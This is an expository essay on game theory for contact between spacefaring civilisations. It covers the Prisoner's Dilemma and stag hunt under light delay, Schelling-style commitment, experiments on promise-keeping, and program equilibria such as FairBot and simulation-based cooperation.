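# Commitment and predictability in cooperation between spacefaring civilisations

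## The Prisoner's Dilemma between civilisations

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. It is the best-known problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists, biologists and philosophers use it to study cooperation among firms, animals and people. A smaller literature applies it and similar games to civilisations around different stars. Nobody has detected a civilisation around another star, so this literature is about what two civilisations would have reason to do if they learned of each other.

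One argument holds that civilisations light years apart can cooperate reliably only if each knows the other's decision rule in advance, meaning what the other will do in each situation it may face. They are too far apart to question, watch or punish one another in time.

### The game and its payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story about a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

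Two civilisations, A and B, can take the place of the robbers. Cooperating might mean sharing knowledge and leaving the other in peace, while defecting might mean taking the other's knowledge without sharing any, or preparing an attack. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives A more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. To work out that defection is its better choice, A needs to know only its own payoffs,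 not B's payoffs or whether B is rational.

Trusting B does not give A a reason to cooperate either. Suppose B cooperates with probability p, whatever A does. On average, A gets 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so the more confident A is that B will cooperate, the more A expects to gain by defecting.

The payoffs must include everything a player cares about, including guilt and sympathy. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that the prison story fails here because human readers sympathise with the other prisoner and so do not really prefer to betray him. He instead imagines humanity facing an alien agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. Both want a substance that cures a fatal human disease and can also be used to make paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people,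 mutual defection saves one billion, and humanity saves three billion if it alone defects. Most readers will want to save the three billion. A civilisation with no shared ancestry or history could be such a partner, which makes the contact case a purer dilemma than most human ones.

All of this concerns a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once. If they meet repeatedly and remember what happened, each can answer a defection by defecting later, and losing future payoffs of 3 can outweigh the extra 2 gained from one defection. But if both know which round is the last, both have reason to defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can then change the last one, so they have reason to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Repetition therefore helps cooperation most when neither player knows which round will be the last.

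### The assurance game

Swapping the two highest payoffs, so that each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 3, turns the game into an assurance game. It is also called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can abandon the hunt and catch a hare alone. The best reply to cooperation is now cooperation, while the best reply to defection is still defection. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual cooperation with 5 for each player and mutual defection with 1 for each. A player's only reason to defect is the risk of being the lone cooperator and getting 0.

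Trust does help here. With p as before, cooperating gives 5p and defecting gives 3p + (1 − p), so a player should cooperate once p exceeds one third. The required confidence rises with the loss from cooperating when the other player defects. If that payoff is −20 instead of 0, to represent the loss of a planet, p must exceed 21/23, about 91 per cent. Two civilisations that both strongly prefer mutual cooperation will then defect if each sees a ten per cent chance that the other will.

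Several writers on contact think the main danger is a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks for fear that the other will. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that words get their meaning from use in a shared context, so radio signals between strangers, who have no such context, cannot settle what either side intends. They conclude that the two may fall into the trap. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated civilisations that grow, observe, hide and attack. Those indifferent to others' survival fought constantly. Those that preferred not to destroy anyone still sometimes struck first when they were unsure what a growing neighbour would want. Observations and attacks arrive instantly in this simulation, so uncertainty about intentions produced the trap without light delay, the time a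 signal takes to cross the distance.

Taking turns also affects greed and fear differently, because good information about the other's move can remove fear but not greed. Suppose A moves first and B sees the move. In the assurance game, B's best reply to cooperation is cooperation, so A foresees this and cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B can answer cooperation by defecting and get 5 instead of 3, so A foresees this and defects. David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Neither helps the other, because the one who gets help first has no reason to return it.

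### What distance changes

Neighbours on one planet have ways out of both games. A court can fine any defector 3, which lowers the defector's payoffs from 5 to 2 and from 1 to −2, so that cooperation dominates. Two civilisations have no authority above them to collect such a fine, so their agreements would have to work without enforcement. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, expects that they could hardly even monitor compliance.

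Distance also limits what each civilisation can know about the other's choice when it makes its own. Suppose A and B are L light years apart, with L = 100. On a shared calendar, A decides in year 0 and B in year 60. News of A's decision reaches B in year 100, and news of B's reaches A in year 160. Neither knows the other's choice when it decides, so the game treats their moves as simultaneous even though they are 60 years apart. The same is true of any two decisions by A and B made less than L years apart, which physicists call spacelike-separated. Fourny (2020), in *Games in Minkowski Spacetime*, built a class of games on this fact and illustrated it with a Prisoner's Dilemma between a player on Earth and a player on Mars, where light takes about four minutes at best to travel between them. Observers in motion relative to each other can even disagree about which of two spacelike-separated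 events came first, a point that Fourny's earlier *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) also applies to games.

B could wait until year 100 and move second. That would restore the order of moves that removes the fear of defection in an assurance game, but A would have been vulnerable for a century and would not learn B's answer until year 200.

Asking is just as slow, because a question and its answer take 2L years, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, points out. By Korhonen's estimates, a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light years apart on average, so one exchange would take 400 years. With a hundred thousand civilisations, the average distance would be about 430 light years and an exchange would take 860 years. The answer would also be L years old on arrival. Lane, in *Self-Preservation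 and Information*, imagines a civilisation 100 light years away that picks up Earth's broadcasts from the 2020s. It cannot tell what humanity has become since, or what humanity will have become by the time a response arrives. A truthful answer about how a civilisation decides could be out of date in the same way, because the government that sent it may no longer exist.

Some attacks leave nobody to retaliate. Korhonen calculates that a 1,000-kilogram object at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.33 billion tons of TNT, about half his estimate for the world's nuclear stockpile. At 99 per cent of light speed it carries nearly forty times that energy. By his rough calculation, a telescope of Hubble's sensitivity would spot a probe at 12 per cent of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact. The threat of later punishment sustains cooperation in repeated games, but a civilisation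 that loses its only planet cannot punish its attacker. Korhonen thinks first strikes are a bad gamble, because an attacker could rarely be sure of leaving no survivors or witnesses, but even if he is right, the victim cannot undo the strike. Trade in knowledge differs because the two sides can build it up in small instalments, and a cheated partner can stop sending.

### Four premises and a conclusion

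The argument for knowing decision rules in advance can now be set out in order.

1. Dealings between civilisations resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. Each civilisation cooperates only if it expects cooperation back.
3. That expectation must rest on knowing how the other decides.
4. Distance rules out finding this out during the dealings.
5. So each civilisation must know the other's rule beforehand.

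Premise 1 assumes payoffs that nobody has observed. Fischer and Avrashi (2024), in *Identifying optimal decision-making strategies and determining effective messaging*, instead drew 100,000 two-player games with random payoffs and looked for advice that would do well across all of them. Random games are not evidence about which games civilisations face, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is only one of many candidates, and the assurance game is another serious one.

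The two-player table may also omit a player. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike a newly found neighbour. Ten of them fix the list of players in advance, but no civilisation can know that its own list is complete. Dam proves that the best choice when only the two known parties are considered is guaranteed to stay best, whatever else the chooser believes, only if the chooser's probability that an unseen party will intervene is below a certain limit. Without further assumptions, that limit is always below one half. In one of Dam's examples, where the neighbour is a known aggressor and striking it looks plainly right, the limit is only about 0.445.

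Premise 2 is true, since cooperating with an expected defector yields 0 instead of 1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, expecting cooperation is no reason to cooperate. If B will cooperate whatever A does, A does best by defecting, which yields 5. A has reason to cooperate only if it believes that B's choice is likely to match its own. Fischer and Avrashi calculate how likely a match must be. If q is the probability that both sides choose alike, cooperating yields 3q and defecting yields q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better once q exceeds 5/7, about 71 per cent. Decision theorists dispute whether a player may reason this way when its choice has no effect on the other's. In an assurance game, expecting cooperation is reason enough to cooperate.

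Premise 3 is the most open to challenge. Without having seen B's rule, A could form its expectation from B's past conduct, from similarities between the two civilisations, or from a guess at B's interests. Much of the argument depends on whether any of these is reliable enough at a distance of centuries.

Physics supports premise 4, but the words "during the dealings" make it depend on how long the dealings last. Two civilisations 200 light years apart could exchange 25 questions and answers in dealings that lasted ten thousand years. Lane suggests that a very long-lived civilisation might weigh a risk a million years off much as humans weigh one a century off. Such a civilisation could ask and wait for the answers. The premise is most likely to hold when a single quick, irreversible act decides the outcome.

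Fischer and Avrashi's advice conflicts with the conclusion in 5. They recommend that humans send no statement of their goals or intentions, even friendly ones, because any such content may reveal a difference. Instead, they would send neutral signals that suggest likeness. A more drastic school, named after Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, would send nothing. In Fischer and Avrashi's simulation, humans got the best average result when the aliens were certain that both sides would choose alike and the humans assumed only a 50 per cent chance of it. Under the payoffs in the table above, humans with that belief would signal complete likeness and then defect, because 50 per cent is below the threshold of 5/7. Changing the payoffs would not solve this problem, since the threshold is above one half in every Prisoner's Dilemma. A recipient that had worked this out would have little reason to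 believe the signal and would still want to know the sender's rule.

### Enough and necessary

The premises imply that cooperation is unreliable unless each civilisation knows the rule by which the other decides. They do not establish that this knowledge is enough to produce cooperation. People easily confuse the two claims. The second would be false if even one pair of civilisations knew each other's rules and still defected, while refuting the first would take a dependable way to cooperate without that knowledge.

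"Enough" is in trouble at once if it means any rule at all. Suppose A knows for certain which of three rules B follows.

| B's known rule | A's payoff for cooperating | A's payoff for defecting | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | Defect |
| Do whatever A does | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

Cooperation depends on the content of a civilisation's rule as much as on whether others can see it. Knowing for certain that the other civilisation will always defect only confirms that A should defect too, and knowing that it will always cooperate gives A a reason to exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same pattern among computer programs that can read one another before playing. Programs that always defect get only the mutual-defection payoff against their own copies, and programs that always cooperate get the lowest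 payoff against any program built to exploit them.

Only the last rule in the table, which makes B's action depend on A's, gives A a reason to cooperate. Distance makes that rule hard to follow because B will not see A's move for L years. B must either wait or respond to something it can know beforehand, such as A's own rule. If both adopt the copying rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with it, and the rule does not determine which occurs. If B waits and sees that A has cooperated, it can still get 5 by breaking its rule and defecting, instead of 3 by following it. Knowing B's rule therefore gives A a reason to cooperate only if B has bound itself to follow the rule after seeing A's move.

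## Commitment as binding a later choice

B's copying rule reassures A only if B cannot, or will not, drop it after A has cooperated. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described how people and governments can bargain by voluntarily and permanently giving up freedom of choice. A commitment, in this sense, is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive.

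In one of his examples, a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying $18,000. The buyer can improve his position by making some of his own options worse. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who sees the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

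The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, because the third party wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A commitment holds only while everyone who can cancel it refuses to or cannot be reached.

### Intentions, forecasts and cheap talk

Suppose A's knowledge will reach B in year 100, and B must then decide whether to send its own in return. B may already intend to send it, but B can abandon that intention without losing anything. A's analysts may forecast that B will send it, but even a good forecast doesn't change B's incentives. B may also announce that it will send it, which economists call cheap talk if the announcement itself changes nobody's payoffs. A commitment differs from all of these because it changes what B can do in year 100, or what B would lose by a given choice. Schelling draws a similar line between talk and moves. A move involves a visible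 loss or risk, or narrows later choices, and so provides evidence that words alone do not.

Cheap talk can fail even in the assurance game, where both sides would like to cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, if B plans to defect, it gets 3 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects. If B plans to cooperate, it gets 5 if A cooperates and 0 if A defects. B wants A to cooperate in both cases, so it would announce cooperation whatever it planned, and A learns only what B wants A to do. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* sets out this argument, which was made by the game theorist Robert Aumann. The argument applies with more force to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector gets 5 instead of 1 if A believes its announcement.

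### Threats, warnings and promises

An unconditional commitment fixes what an agent will do, and Schelling treats it as equivalent to moving first. A conditional commitment fixes how the agent will respond to someone else's move. Threats and promises are usually conditional.

Schelling defines a threat as a commitment to a response that the agent would rather not carry out if the occasion arose. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser may doubt it. A promise commits an agent to a response that the other side wants and that the agent will be tempted to withhold. Schelling argues that an agreement needs promises whenever it leaves someone a reason to cheat. So corporations value the right to be sued, because few people would lend to a firm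 they could not take to court. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but both are worse off if the prisoner cannot make that promise binding.

Promises also differ from threats in that an agent has to keep them when they work. A threat that works is never carried out, so even an enormous one can leave the agent that makes it no worse off. The automatic doomsday devices of fiction make threats believable, but cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends mainly on promises.

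### The dilemma played in sequence

When A moves first and B sees the move, B can follow any of four rules. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B always cooperates | B always defects | B copies A | B does the opposite of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the only equilibrium is for A to defect and for B to defect whatever A does. Copying A's move is not part of any equilibrium, because B would gain by defecting once A had cooperated.

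B can escape this by binding itself, before A moves, to copy A's choice. A then does best by cooperating, so giving up the option of exploiting A raises B's payoff from 1 to 3. Once A has cooperated, B would gain another 2 by breaking its promise, so the expected penalty for breaking it must be greater than 2. A penalty of 3 that B has an even chance of escaping averages only 1.5, which is too little.

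A may be unsure whether B will keep the promise. If A thinks B will keep it with probability p, A's average payoff is 3p from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so A should cooperate once p exceeds one third. The threshold is the same in the assurance game, and in both cases it rises to 91 per cent if A would lose a planet when betrayed. Greater confidence in B makes cooperation more attractive to A here, whereas in the one-shot dilemma it made defection more attractive. This is because p is now the chance that B will return A's cooperation, and A forfeits that return by defecting.

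B's promise to cooperate has to depend on what A does. If it were unconditional, A would exploit it by defecting, and B would get 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without promising anything. B does not need to bind itself to the hostile half of the copying rule, because if A defects, defecting already gives B 1 instead of 0. Schelling calls this half a warning. B has to bind itself only to the friendly half, which is to cooperate if A does. In another game Schelling describes, a player must bind itself to act against its own later preference whichever move the other makes, so it needs both a threat and a promise.

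A also has to learn of the commitment before acting. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter and are bound by their oaths as soon as they sign them. Two of them can sign incompatible oaths before either letter arrives, and then neither can give way. Between civilisations 100 light years apart, news of any new commitment takes at least a century to arrive, and the other side can make an incompatible commitment in the meantime. This is one reason races to commit first are dangerous.

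The commitment must also last. If B binds itself in year 0, A hears of it in year 100 at the earliest, and news of A's cooperation reaches B in year 200. B's promise is useful to A only if whoever governs B two centuries later still cannot break it without a significant loss.

If A and B decide less than L years apart, neither sees the other's move in time to copy it. Schelling notes that when both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma must choose simultaneously, both must bind themselves by a promise. Each would want its promise to depend on the other's. Computer scientists have formalised this idea with programs that read each other's code.

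### Plans that stop being best

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can lead to a worse outcome even when a government wants what its citizens want. Suppose a central bank announces low inflation, and firms and workers agree on wages based on that. The bank can then raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected, because the agreed wages cost employers less in real terms. Firms and workers foresee this and build higher inflation into their wages, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes this as their contribution to an older debate. Their argument against discretion, the freedom to choose the best policy afresh each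 time, does not depend on poor information or on governments' appetite for revenue, as other arguments do.

They also consider a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. If people build there anyway, the government will find it worth paying for dams to protect them. People expect this, so they build. A law ruling out the dams would keep the plain empty, even though breaking it would look sensible once there were houses to save.

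B's copying rule is time-inconsistent in the same way. It is B's best plan before A moves, but once A has moved, B does better by defecting, even without new information or a change of values.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a traveller in the same position. His car breaks down in a desert, and he asks a passing stranger for a lift, promising a reward when they reach his home. He always does what is best for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying will only cost him money. He knows he will not pay, so his promise is insincere. The stranger can tell, and leaves him there.

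The stranger in this story corresponds to A, and the traveller to B. The traveller is completely honest and the stranger reads his decision rule correctly, yet they fail to cooperate. Parfit observes that it would be better for the traveller to be someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him. A contract that a court at home would enforce would also save him, and that is the kind of remedy Schelling had in mind. Philosophers disagree about whether a traveller who has reached home acts rationally by paying. Some think he should consider only what paying will now bring about, which is nothing good for him. Others think he should judge the rule as a whole, and people who follow a rule of paying get out of deserts. A can leave this dispute unsettled as long as it knows which view B will act on.

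### Promises that nothing enforces

Laboratory experiments mostly find that promises affect cooperation even when nothing enforces them, although such promises should have no effect on players who care only about their payoffs in the game. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally 1995) pooled several decades of experiments on social dilemmas, which are games that share the Prisoner's Dilemma's conflict between private and joint interest, often with more than two players. The chance to meet and talk raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points. A later pooling of 45 results found a smaller effect for written messages (0.46 standard deviations) than for face-to-face discussion (1.21), which would hardly be possible between civilisations light years apart.

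In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied written promises in a game much like the sequential dilemma. The first player could stay out, which gave each player $5, or go in. If the first player went in, the second could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave the second player $10. It gave the first player $12 unless the die came up one, in which case the first player got nothing, for an average of $10. A first player who received nothing could not tell whether the second had kept the $14 or rolled a one. The players were anonymous and met only once.

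When second players could send a note beforehand, the share who chose to roll rose from 44 to 67 per cent, and the share of pairs in which the first player went in and the second chose to roll rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a version where staying out paid each player $7, the share of such pairs rose from 8 to 31 per cent. Notes from the first player made no significant difference. Across the two versions with notes from second players, 79 per cent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise.

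These rates were high enough to change the first player's best choice. Going in was worth $10 times the chance that the second player would roll. Without messages, that was $4.40, less than the $5 for staying out. After a promise in the same version, it was $7.50, because 75 per cent of promisers rolled.

Some of the gap between those who promised and those who did not may exist because people who make promises are already more trustworthy. In a similar game, Ismayilov and Potters found that people who had written a promise were more trustworthy than others even when the message was never delivered. This difference cannot explain all of Charness and Dufwenberg's result, because second players as a group cooperated more when notes were allowed.

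Why people keep such promises matters for judging whether aliens would. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated expectations from promises by giving some players new partners after the messages, so that a player could face someone who expected cooperation because of another person's promise. Changed expectations could not account for the effect, and Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word. Fear of the experimenter's opinion does not seem to be the reason either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment under a double-blind procedure, meant to remove concern about what an onlooker would think, gave results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

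Delay would be unavoidable in cooperation between stars. *Trust and Promises over Time* describes a trust game with more than 700 participants in which communication still had a large effect on cooperation despite a gap in time after the message. No experiment can test a gap of a century, in which the people who made the promise would die.

Promises between people help on average, but they are not dependable. Feltovich reports a trust game in which a message from the second player had little effect, while letting the first player see the second's previous decision raised cooperation substantially. Studies of pledges in group dilemmas have also had mixed results, and announcements that consist only of numbers have tended to have little effect.

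The successes do not refute the theory, because payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are supposed to include guilt. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, a second player gave up $4 by rolling. Someone who rolled only because of a promise must have valued keeping it at more than $4. For that person the promise worked as a commitment, with guilt as the penalty for breaking it. For A to rely on this in B, B would need a similar reluctance to break its word, strong enough to outweigh stakes far larger than $4. A would also need grounds for believing that B's reluctance was that strong. Human players have some grounds because they have lived among other humans, but a civilisation that has just detected a stranger has none.

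### Making promises binding without a court

A penalty that B arranges in advance could take the place of conscience. James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested a version of this. Before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, players could offer to pay each other for cooperating. Suppose each offers the other 2.5, with the payoffs used here. If A cooperates, B gets 5.5 by cooperating, including A's payment, and 5 by defecting, before subtracting the 2.5 it owes A either way. If A defects, B gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation therefore dominates for both players. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each ends with 3.

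Andreoni and Varian found that letting players offer to pay each other for cooperating increased cooperation without making it universal, and Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) followed up their experiment. In *Contracting in the trust game*, Bracht (2010) let the second player offer to pay the first for cooperating. When an efficient outcome was possible, pairs reached it two-thirds of the time, and concerns about fairness seem to have interfered in the other cases. These offers were binding because the experimenter made sure that players paid what they had offered.

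Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, modelled a population whose members could agree on compensation before starting a joint venture, but arranging the agreement had a cost. Cooperation reached substantial levels when this cost stayed within certain limits. Two civilisations would need at least 2L years to exchange an offer and a reply, and they would still have nobody to enforce the compensation.

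Schelling suggests several ways to manage without a collector. One is to trade in small instalments, although at 100 light years ten instalments with a reply to each would take 2,000 years. Another is to exchange hostages. Schelling points out that a country that gives up its defences in effect makes its whole population hostages without sending anyone abroad. Civilisations could do the same at any distance, provided each could tell whether the other had disarmed.

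Distance can even help with commitment. Schelling mentions a negotiator who sends a messenger with a fixed offer so far away that no new instructions can arrive before the deadline. B could similarly load its knowledge onto a probe with orders to hand it over only if A has shared its own. At half the speed of light, the probe would take 200 years to cross 100 light years. A radio signal takes 100 years, so B could change the orders only during the first century. The probe would also be close enough to see what A had done, so it could act without waiting for news to travel back to B. A would still have to find out what the orders were and whether the probe would obey them.

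## Decision rules that can read each other

Suppose A can read the orders that B has given its probe, and B can read A's. If both sets of orders are the copying rule, the result is still undetermined. Other pairs of orders allow no result. If A must match B's action and B must do the opposite of A's, one of them breaks its orders whatever happens. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give a commercial example in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. Two shops each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, so each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's.

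These rules fail because each takes the other side's action as its input, and neither action is settled until the other is. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by letting a rule respond only to the other side's rule, which is already fixed. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple play a Prisoner's Dilemma through lawyers who know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Each lawyer reacts to whom the other spouse hired, so every pair of lawyers leads to exactly one result. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good for each spouse as not hiring one, whatever the other spouse does, and if both hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

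Decision rules that can read each other would suit civilisations that cannot see each other's actions for L years. If each side already has a full copy of the other's rule, it can work out at home what the other will do, so neither has to wait or move first. But this requires that the copies have already arrived and that both rules are still in force, and the theory assumes both.

Computer scientists study this idea through program games. Each player submits a program, which receives the full text of the other player's program and then cooperates or defects on its player's behalf. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Players are committed to what their programs do because they cannot intervene once the programs are running.

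### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, as did Howard (1988) in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the field its name. He traced the technique to John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

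If A and B both submit the copy-matching program, the texts match and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, with no court to enforce it.

The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a trivial edit, such as a changed comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a world of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An author could add a list of acceptable variants, but it would include only those somebody had thought of. Two civilisations that had never been in contact would be very unlikely to write the same text by chance.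 They would have to agree on one first, and each exchange of proposal and reply would take 2L years.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

A more flexible program would check what the other program does, however it is written. The obvious method is to run the other program, but if A's program runs B's and B's runs A's, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues use proof instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

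The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets FairBot, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which again looks circular. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this. Löb showed that if the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, they also prove P.

The argument for two FairBots then takes five steps.

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
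2. Suppose that P had a proof. FairBot would find it and cooperate, as its instructions require, so P would be true.
3. Step 2 relies only on FairBot's instructions, so the axioms are strong enough to prove it. They therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The proof in step 2 is only hypothetical, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains it the same way. Vladimir Slepnev first found the result and described it in an unpublished draft. A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but later work showed that the argument still holds for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

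A more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other side will defect, does worse as a published rule than one that demands proof of cooperation, even against its own copy. When two of these trusting programs meet, a proof of mutual defection would make both defect. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so they do defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved this and many similar results in computer-checkable form. They also settled an open question about what happens when the trusting program meets a FairBot with the same search limit. The trusting program cooperates and FairBot defects, so with the payoffs used here they get 0 and 5 respectively.

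Two FairBots can cooperate even if their source code differs. They can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different axioms, as long as those axioms have enough in common. This would help civilisations that shared little besides arithmetic.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 3 from them when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and offer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

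The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as hard to interpret as a large neural network. A civilisation's institutions would be hardly any easier to interpret. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program and each program could read its opponent's code. Analysing that code worked so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

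### Simulating the other side

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to stop programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates with a small probability e. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but each also has a chance e of ending the chain by cooperating. If e is 0.1, a chain has nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program before it copies the result, so both players cooperate.

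Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The program simulates the rounds instead of playing them. Civilisations 100 light years apart could hardly play a hundred real rounds, but a computer could simulate that many quickly.

The probability e must be small enough that nobody gains by exploiting the unconditional cooperation. Suppose B submits this program and A always defects. With probability e, B's program cooperates without simulating A, and A gets 5. Otherwise it simulates A, finds that A defects, and defects too, so A gets 1. A's average is 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when e is below one half.

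A might do better by defecting only some of the time. Let A's program cooperate with probability q each time it runs. B's program then cooperates with probability r, where r = e + (1 − e)q. A gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only B does, 1 if neither does and 0 if only A does, so A's average payoff is

3qr + 5(1 − q)r + (1 − q)(1 − r) = 1 − q + 4r − qr.

Replacing r with e + (1 − e)q gives

1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q².

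This equals 1 + 4e when q is 0 and 3 when q is 1. The q² term is negative, so the payoff can rise and then fall as q increases, but not fall and then rise. A therefore does best by always cooperating if the payoff is not falling when q reaches 1. The slope there is (3 − 5e) − 2(1 − e) = 1 − 3e, which is zero or positive when e is at most one third.

When e is between one third and one half, A earns less by always defecting than by always cooperating, but can earn more by defecting occasionally. If e is 0.4, for example, always defecting earns A 2.6, while defecting one time in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 from always cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds for e in a game where a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. e has to be smaller when the temptation to defect is greater.

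The calculation assumes that A's program cannot distinguish a simulation from the real game. If it could, A could cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real game and get a payoff of 5.

The 2022 paper also covers cases where players choose different designs. The table shows A's payoff for each pairing of the programs described so far, except the trusting one, with e set at 0.1 and PrudentBot's second test loose enough to allow for that 10 per cent.

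| A's program | B always cooperates | B always defects | B matches copies | B is FairBot | B is PrudentBot | B simulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Matches copies | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Simulates | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

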